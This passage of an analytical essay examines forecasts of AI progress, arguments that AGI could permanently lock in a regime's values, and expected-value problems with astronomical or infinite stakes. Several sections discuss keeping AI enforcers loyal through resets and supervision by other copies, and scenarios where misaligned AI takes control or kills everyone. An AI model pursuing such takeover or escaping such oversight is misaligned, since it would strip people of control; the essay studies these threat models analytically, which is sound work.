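| Share of work tasks done with AI | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
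| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| First solution of a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher's predicted date for a solution was about 28 years too late. Todd put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. He was more optimistic than most forecasters about FrontierMath, but still expected AI to get only about a third of the score it reached.

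Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd found that a reader could have done well by expecting what the leaders predicted for the next six months to happen within six to eighteen months. Dismissing their forecasts as marketing would have led to a much larger error. Events have also moved 70–90% as fast as the "AI 2027" scenario described, though many people considered it extreme.

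Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to slow partway back to the older trend. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 10% to 20% takes about as long as a rise from 2% to 4%, so a test can look almost impossible for years before scores rise quickly.

This record is good evidence that AI abilities have advanced faster than nearly everyone expected, and that forecasts of slow progress deserve less trust than they had in 2024. It should also make early automation of AI research seem more likely. But there is less evidence than the table appears to show, because the forecasts were not independent. If one underlying trend runs faster than expected, forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue will all be too low.

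Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. AI revenue exceeded forecasts, but at $100 billion a year it equals only about 0.3% of American GDP. AI's abilities have therefore exceeded expectations, while its wider economic effects have not. This is roughly consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and adoption, but it is equally consistent with rapid change later, once AI can overcome the obstacles to its own use.

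No result in the table is evidence for or against a limit to the change. A system that has scored 94% on a test has almost no room left to show further improvement on it. Reaching a score earlier than forecast shows that progress was faster than expected, but not how far it will continue. The world's population, for example, stayed ahead of the 1960 forecast for three decades without ever coming near infinity.

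## The claim that the change would be permanent

Rapid progress does not show that its results will last. The claim that AGI would change everything forever also contains a tension between endless change and permanent results. Whatever AGI brings about can be permanent only if change stops in at least that respect.

A careful version of the claim avoids the contradiction by naming the feature that lasts and the features that keep changing. The rules of chess have hardly changed in two centuries, but players still find new openings. Similarly, one constitution could stay in force for a million years while the people under it invented new machines and settled other planets. MacAskill and Moorhouse make a claim of this kind in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where they expect an intelligence explosion to be a time of enormous change that could let a regime entrench itself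 for an extremely long time.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for permanence in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They define a feature of the long-term future as locked in when the range of ways it could plausibly turn out has become much smaller. The feature itself may keep changing, as in the philosopher William MacAskill's example of a society that can never escape a cycle of booms and busts, from Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A policy can also be locked in while rulers are free to change it, since they might be almost certain never to want to. Finnveden and colleagues count a set of values as locked in if it lasts for millions of years, even if an alien civilisation eventually puts an end to it.

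### How AGI could preserve an institution's goals

The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. It doesn't require superintelligence. Suppose a world government with such AI wants to enforce its constitution indefinitely.

Permanence first requires an exact record of what the constitution means. A written text preserves too little of that meaning. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers, for example, what they think of a technology they never imagined. An AI system, however, could discuss thousands of difficult cases with the founders, and the government could store the whole system and consult a fresh copy whenever a dispute arose. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. This step assumes that a stored mind can capture what the founders meant.

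The record then has to survive. Digital data can last far longer than any medium that holds it, because a computer can compare several copies and restore the version that most of them share. Suppose each copy of a single bit has a 1% chance of corruption every year, and the government repairs the copies annually. With three copies, the majority would be wrong about once in 3,400 years. With eleven, it would be wrong about once in 2.3 billion years. A mind contains an enormous number of bits, but every two extra copies cut the error rate almost thirtyfold, so a modest number of copies would be enough. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so the government would have to keep the copies far enough apart that one meteorite could not destroy them all.

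The AI systems that enforce the constitution must also be loyal. Human officials have their own ambitions, and their successors may have different values. AI systems could replace them, but only if someone has solved the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody has done so yet, but they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem. The systems need not be more intelligent than people, and a government without rivals could use slow and expensive methods to check them. If alignment fails altogether, they expect misaligned AI to end up in control, which would not bring back ordinary politics either.

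Loyal systems must also stay loyal as they learn. Perfect storage doesn't guarantee this, because a system's values can change as it correctly processes new information. The government could frequently reset its systems to a state it had already tested, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, or have many copies with different histories vote. Finnveden and colleagues think such methods would probably remove any internal drift the institution wanted to remove, but they have no argument that rules out every possible source of drift.

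Finally, nobody else must be able to overthrow the government. The argument assumes that the government starts with uncontested military and economic power. Soldiers could no longer join a coup, because loyal machines would have replaced them. In the most extreme version, the government replaces the whole population with loyal machines. In a less extreme version, it assigns an AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022, renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or nearly $90,000 a year for each person watched. This was several times the world's annual output per person, so the scheme was unaffordable then. But the price of computing has historically fallen at least sixfold every decade, and the government might need to watch only for powerful weapons, rival armies and unauthorised journeys into space.

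MacAskill adds that a regime that could design its citizens, whether digital or biological, would not need surveillance, because it could give them values that made them support it. People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, or a party member could prove his loyalty by making it irreversible.

### From "could be stable" to "will be stable"

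Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in would be feasible, not that it will happen. They are confident that values could be stored and a dominant institution defended, but are less sure about alignment and drift. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. For lock-in to happen, a determined and well-funded group would also have to win control and want its choices to be irreversible.

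Some people would probably want to make such a change permanent. Rulers have often tried to entrench themselves, and people with good intentions might want to permanently ban a terrible weapon or protect basic rights. MacAskill argues that leaving one's values open to change could seem reckless to anyone who fears that fascists might later take power. But far more people want to keep power for life than want to control events in a million years. Groups that agree on the need for stability may also disagree about what to stabilise.

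*AGI and Lock-in* also gives a statistical reason to expect lock-in. If society has a fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will eventually enter one. If that chance is 0.1%, for example, the probability of entering one within 1,000 years is 63%. This argument works only if society can never leave that state. If it also had a 0.01% chance of leaving each year, it would spend about 91% of its time in stable states, but none would be permanent, and each would last 10,000 years on average.

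Holden Karnofsky, who argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as a weak point of his case. In *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in*, he called his treatment of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that he had no in-depth technical report to support it and could link only to informal notes by Riedel. *AGI and Lock-in* has since supplied much of the missing technical argument, but it contains much less about how likely anyone is to build such a society.

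### Whether the effects of present actions wash out

Sceptics about permanence often argue that the effects of what people do now will "wash out" over time, with extinction as the main exception. Wars end, dictators die and values change, so the world in a million years may be much the same whoever wins power this century.

There is good evidence that the effects of large shocks can fade within decades. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* cites studies of the places in Japan and Vietnam that American bombers hit hardest. Half a century later, these places did not differ significantly from less damaged ones in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Researchers have found a few effects that may have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that lost the most people to the slave trade.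 But such findings are rare, and other researchers dispute many of them.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and co-authors, replies that AGI could end this pattern. It defines lock-in as civilisation entering, or being drawn towards, a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, and judges this at least as likely as extinction this century. Besides institutions that AGI enforces, it describes a route that needs no world government. If the distances between stars made defence much easier than attack, different groups could settle different star systems and keep them indefinitely. The initial division of space would then change only through trades and gifts. This assumes that defence keeps its advantage as technology improves, which it has not done on Earth, where castles and trenches protected their defenders only until somebody invented a better way to attack.

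MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel. The ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always settles in a slot, so past turmoil does not prove that turmoil will continue. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats the historical record as conclusive, but it doesn't show that history will settle. The case for that has to rest on the particular mechanisms, such as loyal enforcement. The bombing studies are weak evidence against those mechanisms, because the survivors of Hiroshima wanted to rebuild their city and nobody was trying to keep it in ruins. An entrenched regime would repair any damage to its own rule.

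Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, points out that an action has lasting influence only if its result lasts and the alternative would have lasted too. If a country adopts a bill of rights that it would otherwise have adopted fifty years later, the bill may survive for ten thousand years, but the people who pushed it through made a difference for only fifty. Lock-in could make either outcome last, because a regime that could preserve the bill of rights could also preserve its absence.

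Thorstad uses "washing out" in another sense, which lock-in does not address. He means that the possible good and bad effects of an action largely cancel out when nobody can tell which are more likely. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, but even now it is very hard to say whether the change was for the better. A permanent effect could be just as hard to judge in advance.

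### Why past regimes did not last

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Finnveden and colleagues argue that such regimes failed for reasons that AGI could remove. Foreign armies destroyed some, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Others changed when their leaders died, fell to rebels, or lost support as new technology spread new ideas. Machines need not die or rebel, and new technology would stop disrupting society once everything important had been invented.

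Removing one cause may achieve little if the others remain. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg finding that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways first. The argument for lock-in holds only if all the causes disappear together. Foreign rivals may be the hardest to remove, because that requires conquest or a very broad agreement.

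The economist Robin Hanson argues in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that the values of an immortal power could still change. Cities, nations and companies can outlive any person, but their values change. Software can be copied for ever, yet it "rots" as the systems around it change. Even an immortal power with stable values would have to take over the world to impose them, and Hanson doubts that a single AI system could take over by suddenly outgrowing everyone else.

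Hanson is right that immortality is not enough. *AGI and Lock-in* answers part of his objection, because it relies on resets and supervision as well as copying. A company can't bring back its founders as they were on the first day and ask whether they approve of what it has become. His doubt about a takeover still stands, since the paper assumes a dominant institution without showing how one would arise. One could arise through a sudden leap by a single AI system, but an alliance of governments could also create one by treaty, or two rival powers could build machines to enforce a permanent agreement between them, if each could verify what the other's machines would do.

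Natural disasters are a smaller threat. Asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions endanger human civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust and killing crops, and machines with nuclear power would not need crops. But even if copies are safe from a local fire, they may share a design flaw, so an attack that works on one could work on all of them. Finnveden and colleagues name such hacking as their main uncertainty about the military side of the argument.

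Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so he says "forever just isn't at issue". Finnveden and colleagues largely agree, and consider alien civilisations the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable order. An institution that survived for about 150 billion years might never face rivals again, because the expansion of space would by then have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach. But it would eventually run out of usable energy, so both sides are discussing a very long but finite time.

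### Old goals in a new world

Even a perfectly preserved goal can become unclear as circumstances change. Suppose a constitution gives every person one vote, and a voter later makes a million copies of their mind. The text doesn't specify whether the copies share one vote or get one each. The founders' stored minds could decide, but they would first have to learn how copying works and how society had changed. Their answer might depend on who explained this to them and in what order.

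*AGI and Lock-in* proposes starting many copies of the original judges, giving each a different summary of the facts, and letting them compare their conclusions. This would expose some arbitrary judgments, but it would not remove the ambiguity if the founders' values had no answer. In that case, the institution could choose a safe compromise and keep its systems away from the question. A very cautious institution could forbid whole areas of philosophy, or halt technological progress so that no new kinds of questions arose.

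Continual change would make permanence harder to achieve, because the more the world changes, the more often an institution has to reinterpret its goals, and the more chances it has to drift. Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, partly because it could give up growth and new technology to do so. Simple rules, such as a ban on one kind of weapon, might survive a great deal of change, but a detailed vision of the good society probably would not unless its guardians held back much of the change that AGI was supposed to bring.

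### The yearly chance of failure

Even a very reliable institution may have some small chance of failing each year. If that chance, r, stays the same, the probability that the institution survives for t years is:

survival = (1 − r)^t, which is close to e^(−rt) when r is small

| Chance of failure each year | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.0045% | effectively zero |
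| 0.01% | 90% | 37% | effectively zero |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9999% | 99.999% | 99.9% |

A state with a 0.1% chance of failure each year would last 1,000 years on average, longer than most states in history. It would still have less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting 10,000 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

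Tarsney uses the same formula for the chance that a difference somebody makes to the world persists after t years. In Tarsney's model, r affects the result more than any other number and is the hardest to estimate. Tarsney keeps it constant partly for simplicity and partly because there is little reason to assume that risks will fall. People a century ago could not have imagined most of the dangers that people worry about most today, and new technology may bring more.

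*AGI and Lock-in* replies that AGI could make the yearly risk far lower than any human institution has managed. Extra copies reduce storage errors exponentially, and an institution could keep improving its defences. MacAskill says this might begin with a government that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure the next twenty, and then secures the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

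Suppose the government has a 5% chance of failing in each of these periods, and each period is twice as long as the last. Its chance of surviving ten periods, or about 10,000 years, is 60%. Its chance of surviving thirty, or nearly 11 billion years, is 21%. These odds are much better than a constant yearly risk would give, but they still fall towards zero. If the risk also halved from one period to the next, the government would have about a 90% chance of never failing. An institution can have a chance above zero of lasting for ever only if its yearly risks add up to a finite total over all future time.

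The reply therefore shows that the risk need not stay at 0.1%. It is much less certain that any institution could make the risk fall so far. Experience could hardly show it, since even three million years without a failure would only just be good evidence that the yearly risk was below one in a million. Designers would have to rely on theory, which covers only the failures they have thought of. Calculations about independent copying errors, for example, don't account for a mistake in the constitution or a shared flaw in the machines that enforce it.

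Uncertainty about the risk also makes survival more likely than the average risk would suggest. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the design is sound and has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing each year, and a 20% chance that it has a hidden flaw and has a 0.1% chance of failing each year. The average risk is 0.02% a year, which, if it stayed constant, would leave a 14% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The true chance is about 80%, because a sound design would almost certainly last that long and a flawed one would almost certainly fail within that time. Survival therefore depends mainly on whether somebody gets the design right, and nobody has a good estimate of how likely that is.

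### Extinction needs no upkeep

Extinction needs nothing to maintain it, whereas a constitution lasts only while something enforces it and could fail in any year. Sceptics can therefore doubt that any regime would last a million years and still accept that human extinction would.

Human extinction would be permanent, but another civilisation might eventually replace ours. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these guesses imply at most about a 25% chance that it would stay empty, though they are very speculative.

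AI could also kill everyone and then build its own civilisation. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that someone who cared only about whether a civilisation of human origin survived would have no reason to count this as a failure. Humanity's extinction would last without any upkeep, but the new civilisation's goals would have to be copied, supervised and defended to last, like those of any human government.

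## The claim that the stakes are infinite

A change that lasts for billions of years could affect far more people than have ever lived. Some philosophers conclude that making a long, good future even slightly more likely matters more than almost anything else people could do. Most versions of the argument assume that the future is enormous but finite, though a few assume that it is infinite, which makes the arithmetic very different.

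### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He put the number of stars at about 10^13. If each star supported ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10^23 people at once. Computers that simulated human minds could hold many more. Bostrom assumed that one star's resources could power 10^42 operations a second and that a human brain needs about 10^17:

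10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per star / 10^17 operations per mind = 10^38 minds

By this estimate, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 possible lives. If simulated minds are excluded, the estimated loss is still more than ten trillion possible lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, which could include the lock-in of a bad regime. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay wastes only a small part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. Suppose that the future would last a billion years at a steady value. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of that value, and raising the probability of reaching that future by one percentage point gains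 1%. Bostrom therefore judged that a one-point cut in existential risk would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. "Astronomical waste" strictly means the loss from delay, but EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that many writers use the phrase for the loss from extinction.

The same arithmetic gives great weight to tiny changes in probability. If 10^23 people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, 10^30 people will live over a billion years. An action that raised the probability of this future by one part in 10^20 would be worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people now alive.

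The calculation assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones, that the value of separate lives can be added together, and that distance in time hardly matters. Bostrom also considered the view that only people who already exist, or who will exist anyway, count. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. He thought this would be a very large disaster but roughly comparable with poverty and disease, unless living people had some chance of surviving to enjoy the settled universe. That chance would be a reason for speed as well as safety.

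### What a literal infinity does to expected value

All these numbers are finite, and Bostrom set infinite consequences aside in a footnote. His method of comparing expected values would not work with an infinite stake, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite.

| Action | Chance of an infinite gain | Certain cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful project | 50% | none | infinite |
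| Reckless project | one in a trillion | a billion lives | infinite |
| Doing nothing | one in 10^100 | none | infinite |

The calculation cannot rank these actions, although the first is plainly better than the second. Even doing nothing has infinite expected value, unless it is certain that nobody will reach the infinite gain by accident.

One possible fix is to rank actions by their probability of an infinite gain. This ranks the careful project first, but finite losses then matter only when two probabilities are exactly equal. Under this rule, losing a billion lives would be acceptable if it raised the chance from 50% to 50.0000001%.

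If AGI could bring either endless happiness or endless misery, its expected value is also undefined, because infinity minus infinity has no defined result. For example, the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … gives 0 when grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 when grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. The total value of infinitely many good and bad lives would similarly depend on the order of counting. Banning AGI would not avoid the problem, because a world without it might also lead to either outcome.

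Physics makes an infinite gain very improbable. Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward* that humanity can reach only a finite amount of space. Such evidence would nearly settle most arguments, but it makes no difference to this one, because a chance of one in 10^100 has the same infinite expected value as a chance of 50%. Evidence about AGI is therefore irrelevant to an argument that relies on infinite stakes, and the same argument works equally well for any other project that might conceivably bring an infinite reward.

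### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal used this kind of reasoning to defend religious belief. He argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness is worth more than any earthly pleasure a believer gives up. A standard objection is that other gods could exist who reward different behaviour. The same objection applies to AGI, because one person could claim that building it quickly offers the only chance of endless happiness, and another could claim the same about never building it.

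In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) call Pascal's attitude "infinity obsession". Someone with this attitude prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to a guaranteed finite reward of any size.

"Pascal's mugging", a story Bostrom published in 2009, raises a similar problem even though the reward is finite. A mugger without a weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magical powers to repay him with a vast number of happy days. Suppose Pascal thinks there is one chance in a thousand trillion that the mugger will keep the promise. The mugger can then offer a million trillion days, which are worth a thousand days in expectation. A large enough promise seems to make the trade worthwhile however sceptical Pascal is.

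Pascal could reply that larger promises are less believable. This protects him if his confidence falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, but it is hard to show that his confidence should always fall that fast. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, calls the story a compelling argument against such trades when only a person's own interests are at stake, but defends them when the stakes are moral.

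### Possible responses and their costs

Beckstead and Thomas show why the problem is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then to swap that for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the reward by ten and reduces its probability by only a thousandth.

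| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than one in 10^21 |

Every trade looks like an improvement, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices has at least one of three unwelcome implications. If the theory is "reckless", one should accept the whole series. If it is "timid", one should refuse some trade, however much larger the reward. Otherwise, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

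**Bounded value.** One way to be timid is to suppose that value has a ceiling. Extra years then add less and less value, and the devil's trades stop being attractive near the ceiling. But this has strange consequences elsewhere. Suppose ten billion happy years come very close to the ceiling, and consider two bets on a coin toss. The first gives ten billion happy years for heads and an hour of misery for tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years for heads and an hour and one second of misery for tails. The first bet can be better, because the extra happy years add so little value that one more second of misery outweighs them.

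A ceiling on the world's total value also makes choices depend on irrelevant facts. If enough good lives had existed in distant galaxies, the world might already be close to its ceiling, and helping hundreds of millions of poor people would hardly matter. Wilkinson raises the same objection using events in ancient Egypt. The ceiling that physics sets may also be so high that the devil could make thousands of trades before it stopped him.

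**Ignoring tiny probabilities.** In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The simplest version of this rule fails because every outcome is improbable if described in enough detail. For example, ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the best and worst extremes of each gamble, except to break ties.

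Even the repaired rule depends too much on where the threshold lies. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives could count for less than a chance of creating one, if the first probability were just below the threshold and the second just above it. Small risks can also add up. Someone who considered a million independent hazards one at a time, each with a one-in-two-million chance of causing disaster, might ignore them all, although together they would have about a 39% chance of causing at least one disaster.

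**Accepting the result.** Wilkinson defends "fanaticism", the view that a tiny chance of a large enough good is better than a certainty of a modest one. In his main example, a donor with $2,000 can either pay for bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into computers made from an exotic form of matter. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, such computers could support infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson concludes that funding the research is better even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

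He agrees that this sounds absurd, but argues that people have poor intuitions about small probabilities. In one experiment, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in 100 as when it was one in a million. These results show that people often take a 1% risk too lightly, but they are much weaker evidence that people should care about one chance in 10^100.

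The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that people live only once, so they cannot repeat an unlikely gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson answers that many people make moral decisions, and that even fanatical choices will succeed if enough people make them. Humanity alone is too small for this to hold at extreme odds. If eight billion people took a gamble with odds of one in 10^100 every second for a billion years, they would make about 2.5 × 10^26 attempts and almost certainly fail every time. Wilkinson suggests that the universe plausibly contains infinitely many decision-makers, but his answer then relies on a second infinity.

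Accepting fanaticism also creates a logical problem. The St Petersburg gamble, an eighteenth-century puzzle, offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite. A person who maximises expected value would therefore give up any prize they had won for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that other reckless theories face similar problems and that, with weak further assumptions, recklessness leads to infinity obsession, because if a tiny chance of a long enough life is better than a certain reward, the same chance of endless life must be better too.

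Every response has a serious drawback, so a case for action on AGI is much stronger if it doesn't depend on which response is right.

### Whether the probabilities are tiny

People who worry about AI usually reply that they are not relying on tiny probabilities. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. People can take a 5% risk seriously without a theory of how to treat one-in-10^100 chances.

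This is a good answer to the charge that AI risk is itself a Pascal's mugging. But the value of an action depends on how much it changes the risk, not on how large the risk is. An agreement between governments might reduce a 5% risk to 4%, while a single donation might reduce it by one part in a trillion. The answer therefore works better for governments and large companies than for individuals. According to *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people can escape Pascal's mugging by ignoring very small probabilities and still have reason to prioritize the distant future.

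### Why a high risk does not make survival more valuable

Thorstad accepts expected value for the sake of argument and questions the size of the stakes instead. His simplest model, which comes from Toby Ord, gives every century of human existence the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

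With a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for all the later ones, which comes to v/r. The gain is therefore:

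fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. When the risk is high, there is more of it to remove, but humanity will probably not last much longer even if it survives this century, and these two effects cancel out.

Even removing all of this century's risk gains no more than v, the value of everything good in a century of human life. That is huge by ordinary standards, but not so large that any tiny reduction in risk outweighs all other concerns. Cutting the risk by a trillionth of its size would gain a trillionth of v, and Thorstad suggests that lifting several people out of poverty might be worth more.

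The result changes if later centuries are more valuable, though not by much while the risk stays high. Suppose the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, roughly as it might if people spread through a flat galaxy at a steady speed. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then still worth only 4.5v if the risk is a constant 20%, but about five million v if it is a constant 0.02%. A large future therefore adds little to the value of acting now unless humanity is likely to survive long enough to reach it.

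### Whether the risk could fall and stay low

Bostrom's argument depends on what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk is high now but will soon become very low. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by 10%, assuming a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
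|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

Thorstad compares this to a personal risk of death. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of one weekend, followed by a long and happy life, should do a great deal to survive the weekend. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, so they might do better to enjoy the time left.

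He doubts that the risk will fall so far. New technology has created most of the danger, and future technology will be more powerful. Greater wisdom, international co-operation and spending on safety might all help, but he finds no good argument that they would reduce the risk by the necessary factor of hundreds or thousands.

The main reply is that a safe and very capable AGI could help prevent wars, engineered diseases and dangerous uses of other AI. Thorstad mentions this possibility only in a footnote, where he says it raises too many questions for one paper. In the discussion of Harris's summary of the paper, a reader objected that AGI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils, so leaving it out misses the strongest opposing argument. Another reader thought a paper should have one subject, and that the idea of an AI that permanently fixes everything is "severely unproven".

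The first reader is right that the omission matters. Suppose this century's risk is 20%, and surviving it would bring a 10% chance that the risk falls permanently to one in a million per century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would then be worth about 2,000v. Thorstad's conclusion would hold only for someone who thinks such a fall is very unlikely. The same mechanisms that might preserve an institution for millions of years might also keep the risk low, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely they are to work.

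Humanity's future could be vast even if existential risk never fell to zero. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives the example of a 0.001% risk every thousand years. At that rate, humanity would last about 100 million years on average.

A defender who thought even this unlikely could always rescue the argument by assuming a later risk so low that a one-in-a-billion chance of reaching safety would again dominate the calculation. But this brings back the problem of Pascal's mugging. Thorstad's model is therefore most useful for separating arguments that give lasting safety a serious probability from those that rely on a remote chance of it.

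### Living people as a rounding error

Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, rejects the calculation for a moral reason. He objects that if more than 10^23 potential people have significant weight, the billions alive today become "a rounding error". Eight billion is less than one ten-trillionth of that total. The calculation could justify delaying a medical advance that would save everyone alive today, if the delay made the distant future very slightly safer. Barnett calls this "a ghastly moral stance" and says he would reject it even if he thought AI was more dangerous, although he admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low.

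The calculation gives each living person as much weight as each future one, as a defender could point out, but this does not help the living when the others outnumber them so heavily. Giving future people less weight does not help much. If each counted for a thousandth as much, 10^23 of them would still count as much as 10^20 living people. To protect the living, a theory has to limit the total weight of future people or give no weight to people who might never exist. The first option brings back the problems of bounded value. The second implies that a flourishing civilisation thousands of years from now would be no better than an empty planet, provided nobody suffered in the change from one to the other.

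Counting only existing people does not automatically favour caution. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligent AI could raise this to 1,400. If x is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. But the calculation compares only launching immediately with never launching. Once Bostrom allows for a delay that makes the AI safer, waiting is often better. The threshold also depends heavily on how many years AI would add to people's lives. If it added only 20, the threshold would fall to 33%.

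Slides by Jones (2025) show how much the answer also depends on people's attitude to wealth. If AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, one standard assumption implies that people should accept a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra wealth falls faster as people get richer, the acceptable risk drops to 2% or less. It rises to about 25% if AI also halves death rates, because people then gain years of life as well as wealth.

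### What finite stakes can justify

In his paper on spending, Jones asks how much people should pay to reduce the risk from AI if they care only about those now alive. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they decide on safety rules. This is not a price for which anyone would agree to die. It means that people would together pay about $10 million to prevent one expected death, or about $1,000 each to avoid a one-in-10,000 risk. For a 1% risk, the same value gives:

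1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth more than a year's output. Spread over two decades, this is at least 5% of output each year. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of output in response to a risk of death of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, which no programme is likely to do. In his main example, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's output would achieve half of that reduction. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of output a year for ten years. Across simulations with a wide range of assumptions, the best level averages above 8%, and in most of them spending at least 1% is worthwhile.

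Jones guesses how effective spending would be, and his results depend on those guesses. In some of his scenarios, it is best to spend nothing, mostly because the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In his 2026 slides, he suggests a more cautious figure of a third of 1% of American output, or about $100 billion a year. He considers this easy to justify without giving any value to future generations.
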